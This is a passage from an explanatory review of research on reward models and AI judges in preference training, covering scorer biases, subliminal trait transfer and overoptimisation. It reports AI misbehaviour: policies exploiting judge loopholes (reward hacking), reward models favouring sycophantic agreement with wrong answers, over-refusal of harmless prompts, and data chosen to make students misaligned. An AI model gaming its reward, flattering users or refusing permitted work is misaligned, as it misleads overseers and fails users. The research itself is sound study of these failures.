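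Bharadwaj and colleagues propose correcting the bias with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Further training on these pairs, mixed with Arena examples, cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left RewardBench accuracy essentially unchanged.

Nearly all of the gain came from lower disagreement on vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1 points). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. With 100 pairs per feature, increases of this size could be chance, but there is good reason to expect them, because the response with the feature loses in every new pair. Training on these pairs therefore pushes the reward away from the feature even where the reward already matched people's preferences.

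Some leading reward models already overcorrect for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where correct answers can be identified without preference labels. They had a language model pad the correct answers from an average of about 170 words to about 480. After the padding, an older reward model picked the correct answer more often. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, picked it less often and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

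All five reward models also favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. They also penalised expressions of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with one. These tests measure finished reward models, so they can't show whether people, scorers or the base models introduced the biases.

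Zhou and colleagues measured how often surface features overturn a correct judgment. They took pairs of answers with human labels, had Gemini 2.0 Flash add a feature to the worse one and remove it from the better one, and counted how many of a scorer's correct choices flipped. The table gives results for three prompted judges and, in the last two rows, two reward models.

| Scorer | Length | Attractive formatting | Flattery |
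|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% |

These scorers date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones are clearly more robust than GPT-3.5. The reward model in the last row does well on unaltered pairs, so high accuracy on an ordinary benchmark does not guarantee robustness.

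The flip rates may understate biases that many language models share. Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's label still matched the original human label, which left 291 of the 500 pairs for length. This filter removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. But it also removed any pair in which the added length itself misled Gemini, and those pairs would be the most effective examples of the bias.

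### Dialect

Real reward models also show dialect bias, although its size is uncertain. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 of them on African American Language, a variety of English. The researchers translated the non-programming pairs in RewardBench, using rules that speakers of the dialect had helped to check. All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

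All 17 reward models also gave lower rewards to translated texts than to the originals, with standardised differences (Cohen's d) of 0.44 to 1.03. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model preferred a reply in White Mainstream English, the study's term for the standard variety. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to answer users who write in African American Language in White Mainstream English.

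On paired texts written by people, mostly from social media, six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American version and two showed no significant preference. These texts had no prompts and look little like chatbot answers, which could hide a real bias. But the translation rules could also create the appearance of bias. One translated reply has "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model that marks down misspellings would penalise in any dialect.

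The study can't show that machine labels caused the bias. Some of RewardBench's labels come from human judgments, and others rest on the assumption that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker model's. The researchers assumed that each label still held after translation, and they did not group the 17 models by who had labelled their training data. Human labellers are a plausible source of the bias, since earlier work reviewed in *Rejected Dialects* found that tweets in African American Language are more often labelled offensive in toxicity data. A classifier trained on those labels would carry the bias into any preference labels it made. Another possible cause is that the dialect is rare in preference data, which leaves a reward model little to learn from.

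Zhou and colleagues put a statement of identity, such as "I am black", in front of the better answer, and seven reward models switched to the worse answer in 18% to 55% of cases. This is weaker evidence of racial bias than it appears, because such a statement is irrelevant in a chatbot's answer whichever race it names.

### Safety labels that an auditor can trace

The tests described so far infer a scorer's bias from many labels or scores at once. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) aims to make each label checkable. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, only describes the prompt and the answers. It records the topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules turn this description into a verdict on each answer, and the answer with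 the better verdict is labeled as preferred. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

Suppose the topic is harmless, one answer refuses and the other gives useful information. Under the rules, the first is an unjustified refusal and the second is helpful compliance, so the second wins. The record contains the attributes, the rules that applied and the verdicts. Lyu and Rahmani used these records to recompute all 465 labels in their training set without calling the language model again. They also used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules can give the same answer conflicting verdicts. An auditor who disputes a label can tell whether the problem is in an attribute, a rule or the ranking of verdicts, which is not possible with a judge that outputs only its choice.

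The attributes still come from a scorer, and some are wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's descriptions of 200 prompts with the most common answer among six people. Where Llama gave a usable description, it was always right about whether a prompt was framed as fiction, but only 76% of the time about whether it asked for explicit steps. In all 43 errors on steps, Llama marked a request for steps where people saw none. Under the rules, this error can make an unjustified refusal on a sensitive topic count as justified, and recomputing the label from the record will repeat the mistake.

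The choice of language model also matters. With attributes from two other models, the same rules reversed 46 of the 465 labels for one model and 40 for the other.

Lyu and Rahmani also tested whether changing the labelling affects the trained policy. For the original labels, Llama read each prompt with one answer at a time. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same prompt differently depending on the answer. Having Llama describe each prompt once, without an answer, reversed 65 of the 465 labels. They trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on each set of labels, using five random seeds, and tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

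With the new labels, Gemma refused 40.82% of these harmless requests, 2.99 percentage points fewer than with the original labels (95% interval 1.82 to 4.15). The difference in refusals of toxic prompts was too small to detect. In a second comparison, the same Llama model labelled 443 of the pairs as an ordinary judge, choosing each verdict directly. The refusal rate on harmless requests was 5.11 percentage points lower with the rule-made labels than with the judge's labels.

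So reversing 14% of a few hundred labels measurably changed the policy. But no person chose between the answers in these pairs, so the experiment can't show which set of labels is closer to human judgment. The intervals also cover only variation between random seeds, and Lyu and Rahmani describe both comparisons as exploratory.

They also warn about the refusal detector, a fixed set of text patterns that checks the first 400 characters of each response. It measures refusals, not safety or helpfulness. A response it doesn't flag may be useless to someone with a harmless question, or may offer a safe alternative to someone with a dangerous one. The detector is also an automated scorer, so it can make systematic errors too. For example, if training taught Gemma to decline in words the patterns miss, the measured refusal rate would fall even though the model was still refusing.

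## Transfer of unrelated traits through preference labels

Length, bold text and dialect are visible in an answer, so a developer who suspects a bias involving one of them can test for it. Labels might also carry traits of the scorer that are unrelated to answer quality and that no developer would think to look for, such as a favourite animal.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model from training data that never mention the trait. This usually happens only when both models started from the same base model.

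The best-known demonstration is in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026). The team prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the lists came from a GPT-4.1 model that gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. A student model trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, even though the team had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

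Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. If the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data, the student also moves towards that goal, except in a rare case where it moves neither towards it nor away. But the theorem covers only imitation. A scorer ranks texts that another model wrote, so the student does not imitate the scorer.

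### A judge that only chooses between number lists

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings alone can transfer a trait. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge was another copy of the same model, with a prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas. For each continuation, they measured how much more probable it was under the judge with this prompt than with a neutral one. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase the winner and the one with the smallest the loser, then trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO.

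One control student was trained on a neutral judge's labels, and the other on the biased judge's labels with winners and losers swapped. The second control used exactly the same texts as the student trained on the unswapped labels, so only the direction of the labels differed.

| Judge's animal | Judge's labels, shift from neutral control | Swapped labels, shift from neutral control | Total difference | Questions on which the judge's labels gave the stronger preference |
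|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

The shifts come from the log-probabilities of multiple-choice answers, but the paper doesn't state their unit clearly, so the last column is easier to interpret. It compares the two students on 50 wordings of a question about their favourite animal, and would show about 50% if the labels had no effect. The labels clearly changed the student's preference for cats and lions, but hardly changed it for pandas. The reported uncertainties cover only the choice of wordings, not how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

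The label totals are not directly comparable with the text results, because they include the shift from the swapped student, which has no counterpart in the text experiment. For cats, the label total was 13.34, about twice the shift of 6.52 from training on number lists written by a cat-loving model. Relative to the neutral control alone, labels gave a smaller shift than text for cats (5.47 vs. 6.52) and pandas (0.29 vs. 4.64), and a larger one for lions (9.51 vs. 1.40).

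The team then had the trained students write new lists for the judge to label, and trained them again. When the students imitated the winning lists, the total difference rose from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats, from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions and from 1.35 to 1.92 for pandas. With DPO, it fell to 8.24 for cats, 9.58 for lions and 0.18 for pandas. The abstract's claim that traits strengthen over repeated rounds therefore matches the imitation results but not the DPO results.

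These labels also differ from those in an ordinary pipeline. Subtracting the neutral judge's log-probabilities removes everything the two judges have in common, including any shared judgment of quality, so the labels reflect only the effect of the animal prompt.

In an appendix, Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the judge which of two lists it preferred. When the judge was biased only by its prompt, the student trained on its choices had the stronger preference of the two students on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. They read this as a failure to transmit the trait, but the cat result, 0 out of 50, is a large and consistent difference in the wrong direction. One-sided labels can therefore apparently shift a student's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. When the judge was both fine-tuned to love the animal and prompted, the figures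 rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. In the main experiment, the gap between the two students was largest for the judge's own animal, which is some evidence that the trait itself was transmitted.

### Scores on the student's own attempts

A stronger control is to compare two judges with different favourites. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) does this using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The student writes eight attempts at a prompt, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The judge's score is the reward, so there is no separate reward model.

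The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, were small models that wrote lists of numbers or invented words under rules that blocked the animals' names. In the main experiment, Kim and Choi made each judge by prompting or fine-tuning the student's own base model to prefer one animal. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it gave to the list, again without writing a verdict, but this time Kim and Choi did not subtract a neutral judge's score. The preferred animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' effect on the scores.

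Each run had a partner run with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. Transfer, S, is half the difference between the two students' changes in preference. The comparison is needed because training also changes the students' preferences for reasons other than the judge's preference. In one pair, both Llama students moved towards lemurs on a log scale, by 0.59 with a sloth-loving judge and by 0.77 with a lemur-loving judge, which gives an S of 0.09 in favour of sloths.

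The experiment had 48 cells, one for each combination of two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two cells because the untrained student too rarely wrote valid lists. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate. At that rate, about one of the 17 would be a false positive. In all 17, the student moved in the judge's direction, and six of the 17 used lists containing only numbers. In one of the 17, early lists contained words such as "squishy" and "gooey", which hint at the slug that one judge preferred. The other 16 still passed the 5% threshold when that cell was removed.

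The shifts were small. A typical S of 0.035 means the odds of one animal's name against the other's differ between the two students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student split 50 to 50 between the names, the other would split about 52 to 48. Kim and Choi also sampled answers in twelve cells. The students' choices shifted in only two, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, and neither shift is statistically significant after correcting for the twelve tests.

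To find out which part of the reward transfers the trait, the researchers split each reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the difference between them. When they trained on the average alone, S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in another, while the students moved about as far from their starting policies as before. This rules out the average as the cause. The result was expected, because both students then receive the same reward and can differ only by chance. Doubling the difference was a harder test, but its results were inconclusive. S rose to 0.118 in the first cell and fell to 0.045 in the second, and either change could be due to chance.

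When Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores with their ranks, transfer in the same two cells barely changed (0.060 and 0.095). The order of the attempts, which is what preference labels record, was therefore enough to transfer the trait.

### From the judge's scores to the student's answers

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail.

The first is emission, meaning that the trait shows up in the judge's scores, which happened in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal, but not on the animal's real size. Telling a judge to hate the animal instead of loving it left most of this number bias in place, so the bias seems to come mainly from the animal's name being in the prompt.

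Absorption depends on the student. Take two lists, and suppose that a small change to the student's weights in favour of elephants would make the first list more likely and the second less likely. For small steps the relation also holds in reverse, so training the student to write the first list more often also makes it favour elephants. To a first approximation, one training step changes the preference by

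learning rate × sum over lists of (standardised score × response)

where the response is how strongly a list's log-probability rises with the preference for elephants. If the scores are +1 and −1 and the responses are 0.3 and −0.2, the sum is 0.5 and the student moves towards elephants. With responses of −0.3 and 0.2, the same scores move it away. A judge can therefore push a student against the judge's own preference.

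The third stage, transfer, is the accumulation of these steps over training. The student's lists change as it learns, so a push can appear, disappear or reverse. Across 35 cells, absorption measured before training correlated at 0.49 with the final transfer, but it predicted individual results poorly. A rule based on absorption correctly predicted whether transfer would pass the statistical test in 57% of cells, while always predicting failure would have been right in 61%.

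The last stage is behaviour, a change in what the student answers. A shift in one form of a word may not reach another. Transfer was about twice as large in a cell with sloths and lemurs as in one with warblers and slugs, but of the two, only the warbler and slug cell changed the sampled choices. Only in that cell had the shift reached the capitalised singular, the form the student would use to name an animal.

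### Judges built on other models

When the judge came from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 cells. Average S was 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for judges built on the student's own model. The other family's judges still showed their animal preference in their scores, but they favoured different lists, which did not transfer the preference to this student.

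Sharing a model family was not enough for transfer either. Judges with 8 billion parameters produced no detectable transfer in eight cells that had shown it before, even when they came from the student's own family. The condition for transfer is therefore closer to sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues found the same for training on text. The one exception was that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, which is consistent with this condition because they reportedly share an initialisation.

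On this evidence, the risk is highest when a model scores its own outputs or those of a successor built on the same base model. It is lower when the labeler and the trained model come from different developers, as in Olmo 3, where GPT-4.1 labels the pairs.

But using a different base model does not fully prevent transfer, because a scorer can also influence training by choosing which pairs to keep. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used a model with a particular trait to select subsets of existing preference data. Most pairs correlate only slightly with the trait, but the correlations add up over many selected pairs. A student trained on one subset answered in Spanish, even though the subset contained no Spanish. The effects carried over to other model families.

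*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports similar results for traits that matter more. A model with 1 billion parameters selected 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, and students trained on them with DPO became more sycophantic or more misaligned than students trained the same way on a random subset. In both studies the researchers chose the pairs to convey a trait, so the results show that selection can transfer traits but not how often this happens by accident.

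### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated their experiment with judges prompted to like being rude, harsh or persuasive, and partner judges prompted to like being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi did 40 pairs of runs in each of twelve cells and measured how the students described their own manner.

By the end of training, six cells showed transfer, four towards the judge's disposition and two away from it. The clearest case was a Qwen student whose judge preferred harshness. Its average shift was about 0.95 times the standard deviation between pairs of runs, so the shift was consistent but not necessarily large. Absorption predicted transfer better here than with animals. The three cells with the weakest alignment showed no transfer, and the other nine all initially moved in the direction absorption predicted.

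Kim and Choi conclude that undesirable dispositions reach the student's answers. Their evidence is the probabilities that students gave to statements about themselves, and the choices those probabilities imply. These choices moved in the judge's direction in three cells, by at most 1 percentage point, and in the opposite direction in two. The experiment did not test whether the students were ruder or harsher in conversation.

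### Limits of filtering

These results mean that filtering preference data for content cannot guarantee that a student copies only the intended judgment. A developer can delete every pair that mentions an animal or contains an insult, but lists of numbers contain no such content to delete. Cloud and colleagues searched their filtered data for the trait by reading the most frequent outputs, using a language model as a classifier, and putting the data in the prompt of the student's base model instead of training on it. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

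Kim and Choi propose checking the judge before training. A developer would prompt the judge with a disposition and its opposite, have both versions score the student's own outputs, and measure whether the difference in scores would change the student. This requires a list of dispositions to test, and the student may change most in a trait that is not on the list. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covered 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours. The teacher's favourite gained most in 25% of 900 evaluations, far above the 3% expected by chance. In the other 75%, a different option gained more, often one closely related to the favourite.

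## What happens when a policy is optimised against the copied scorer

A learned reward can agree with its scorer on nearly every pair of ordinary outputs and still produce a bad policy. Training moves the policy towards outputs with the highest reward, and some outputs have a high reward only because of errors in the learned reward.

### How rare errors become common

Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers has some odd feature. The scorer gives these answers −2, but the learned reward gives them +2. All other answers score close to 0, and the reward ranks them exactly as the scorer does. About 0.2% of random pairs contain an odd answer, so the reward agrees with the scorer on about 99.8% of pairs.

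Because the ideal policy weights answers by e^(r/β), the odd answers take over as the penalty weight β falls:

| β | Share of odd answers | Average learned reward | Average score from the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 95.7% | 1.91 | −1.91 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | −2.00 |

A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady progress. Best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, has the same effect without any training. In this example, an odd answer has the highest reward about 10% of the time when n is 100 and 63% when n is 1,000.

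Training can reinforce an error only if the policy sometimes writes the output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit first. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using language-model judges that compared its answers with a reference answer. They followed 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges mark as correct. They calculated the "exposure" of each kind by multiplying the share of the policy's answers that were of that kind, the share of those that the judge accepted, and the 256 answers in a training step. If 2% of the answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of them, training rewards about three per step.

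Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. This was also the kind the judge accepted most readily in only 6 of those runs, and the kind the policy wrote most often in only 2. The delay before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether policies would exploit it (the AUC was 0.379, where guessing gives 0.5). One judge had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the model it was built from. On hard problems, policies exploited this judge in all three runs and the original model in one of three.

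Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless answers in the policy's fine-tuning data, because the policy almost never wrote them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers). Without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps, so a rare error can go unexploited in a short run. All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Under GRPO, the only accepted answer in a group of eight gets a standardised score of 2.47, but if the judge accepts six, each gets 0.54. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore scores highest where honest attempts usually fail.

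### The copy's errors and the scorer's errors

In mathematics a program can check the final answer, so Lyu and colleagues knew when a judge was wrong. Most preference pipelines have no such check, and an error in the learned reward can come from two places:

learned reward − target = (learned reward − scorer) + (scorer − target)

The first gap, between the copy and its scorer, comes from limited data, limited capacity and outputs unlike the training pairs. More labels can narrow it. Bou and colleagues saw reward hacking in their first round, and further rounds of data ended it. The second gap, between the scorer and the target, comes from the scorer's own mistakes, so more labels from the same scorer don't narrow it. Training the policy raises the copy's score, which includes both gaps, so the policy can exploit either one.

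*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down the second gap in a similar way. It writes a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training in which the bias term grows while true quality stays flat or falls. It also notes that, in practice, nobody can observe true quality.

Researchers often get around this by treating a strong scorer's judgments as the truth. They use this "gold judge" to label the training data for weaker scorers, then to evaluate the policies trained against those scorers. The second gap is then zero by definition, so the experiment measures only the first.

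### The gold score rises, then falls

Earlier researchers had used synthetic oracles to test preference learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one to measure what happens under heavy optimisation, for which human labels would have cost too much. The gold judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained copies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against each copy by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

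The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the copy's own reward kept rising. This decline is called overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the change in gold score followed

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets the early gain and b sets the later loss. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero when d = 5. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

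Larger copies had a smaller b, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. Copies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and more data helped above that number. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only limited how far the policy moved, much as ending training early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

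They discuss two main reasons for a gap between the copy's reward and the gold score. Both are forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. One reason is noise. Suppose the copy's reward is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting outputs with high reward then selects equally for quality and for noise, so only half of the gain in reward is a gain in gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the reward, but this kind of noise never makes it fall.

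The decline must therefore have another cause, and they expect it to come mostly from outputs unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better within the training pairs, the copy may learn to reward length without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. On this account, developers could delay the decline by repeatedly labelling the policy's newest outputs and refitting the copy. If the formula for reinforcement learning holds in every round, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score.

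Fresh labels would not close the second gap, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out.

### How far a given amount of data allows a policy to go

The 2022 formulas describe how the gold score changes with distance, but they give no clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their idealised model, the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that has M comparisons to learn from and a KL budget of K can then gain at most

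σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. Even with perfect knowledge of those answers, the policy could do no better than choose the best relevant one. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, averaging 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. A KL budget much above log(pM) therefore brings no further gain and leaves room for overoptimisation.

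The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and copies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest copy, a line in log M fitted about as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy. They also say that human preferences still need to be tested. A developer can use their rule to judge when to stop trusting the copy as a guide to the gold judge, but the rule assumes that the gold judge is right.

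### When a closer copy raises the gold score

The copies in these two studies were reward models that output a single number. Liu and colleagues used the gold-judge design to test whether judges that reason in writing before they score are harder to exploit. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples for judges built on Qwen3 models. One group of judges learned to output the score directly. The other group first learned to imitate both the gold judge's written reasoning and its score, then trained further with reinforcement learning.

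On 738 held-out examples, the two groups agreed with the gold judge almost equally well. The scores are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A 14-billion-parameter model without reasoning scored 41.7 before training on the gold labels and 87.8 afterwards. An 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning reached 89.3.

The team then trained three small language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Most of the policies eventually received close to the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their gold scores were very different:

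| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The judge with written criteria agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the successful judge did, yet policies still exploited it. Agreement on a fixed set of outputs therefore doesn't explain the difference. With larger judges that didn't use reasoning, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall either. Shorter reasoning also gave worse results. The gold score still declined with the smallest judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning,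 which had 1.7 billion parameters.

The gold judge's scores made the problem look solved, but they rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggested that the policies had found a trick. The researchers read the outputs of one policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it scored highly by exploiting weaknesses shared by its own judge, the gold judge and other language-model judges, rather than by giving good answers. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to rule out such outputs, without success.

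The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below only OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) among the models listed beside it. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, compared with 86.8% for o3 on hard prompts. The policies built on the other two starting models did not do as well.

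The two gaps explain how a policy can score well with the gold judge and still be bad. Judges without reasoning made errors that the gold judge did not, so policies that exploited those errors lost gold score. The best reasoning judges copied the gold judge closely enough to avoid such errors, but they also reproduced its weaknesses, which made those weaknesses easier for a policy to learn to exploit. Policies optimised against these judges exploited the second gap, where the gold score rises along with the reward.

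### Larger judges and larger policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a broader gold-judge experiment on story writing. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text. The gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers had it relabel the stories, then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its labels. These judges chose between new pairs of stories throughout the training of policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers then had the gold judge compare the policies and converted its choices into Elo ratings.

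In the law fitted for judges that answer without reasoning, each doubling of the policy's size adds 176 Elo points and each doubling of the judge's size adds 136. A 176-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and a 136-point lead to winning 69%. Increasing the judge's size still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached 1,513 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The law has six coefficients fitted to 16 training set-ups with no repeated runs, so it is less reliable for predicting other experiments than for describing this one.

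Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size than judges that didn't, but the policies trained against them had lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. In one run, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the judge it was trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,972. Similarly, within a single judge's training, a checkpoint that was right on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than a later one that was right on 82.3%.

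This reverses the ranking that Liu and colleagues found, but the two experiments may be compatible. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges only for correct verdicts, and Liu's reasoning judges also failed when they learned from scores alone. In both studies, the better training signal also came from judges that worked like the gold judge, which reasoned in Liu's experiment and answered directly in Raychev's. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a gold judge and its copies may share preferences from before fine-tuning. If so, part of the measured advantage would come from those shared preferences rather than from better stories.

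They could not rule this out, because the gold judge, the smaller judges and the policies all belong to the Qwen3 family. As a check, they had a different judge, also a Qwen3 model, compare the best policies from the two kinds of training. It preferred the ones trained without reasoning in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy trained without reasoning had the same opening line. A judge that is given only two stories for one prompt cannot detect this repetition across prompts.

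### Policies judged by people

Measuring the second gap requires people to judge the trained policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran full training with different reward models and had visitors to a crowdsourcing platform vote on the results. They wanted to find out which cheaper tests of a reward model predict those votes. Because people judge the results, the votes reflect the copy's errors and the scorer's errors together.

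Human evaluators sometimes agree that the policy improved. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language-model judges preferred a policy trained by reinforcement learning to its starting policy in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. By majority vote, human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting policy in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. The annotators clearly agreed with the judges that the trained policy was better, though the test was small and the annotators were not experts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a larger blind comparison on 1,000 search queries, in which experts' judgements agreed with the gains measured by the reward system.

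Other projects have had worse results. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a model for emotionally sensitive conversation, trained with a reward model that had learned to recognise humanlike replies. The reward model did reasonably well when tested alone, but during training the policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences while its replies stopped making logical sense.

The best-documented human check of a toxicity classifier comes from an older paper, DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). The paper used classifiers to remove toxic text from a model's training data, reject toxic outputs and steer the model as it generated text. It fitted no reward to preference pairs, so its results concern the scorer's own errors. It sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and scored them with Perspective. On toxic prompts, the chance that at least one continuation counted as toxic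 fell from 87% for the ordinary model to 8% for the strongest combination of methods. On harmless prompts, it fell from 44% to 1%.

At least three people then rated each of about 300 continuations per method. They also found much less toxicity, and their average ratings mostly ranked the methods in the same order as Perspective's scores. Optimising against a classifier had therefore produced a real improvement. But among the outputs that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic, people disagreed with Perspective more often when the detoxification was stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these outputs were false positives.

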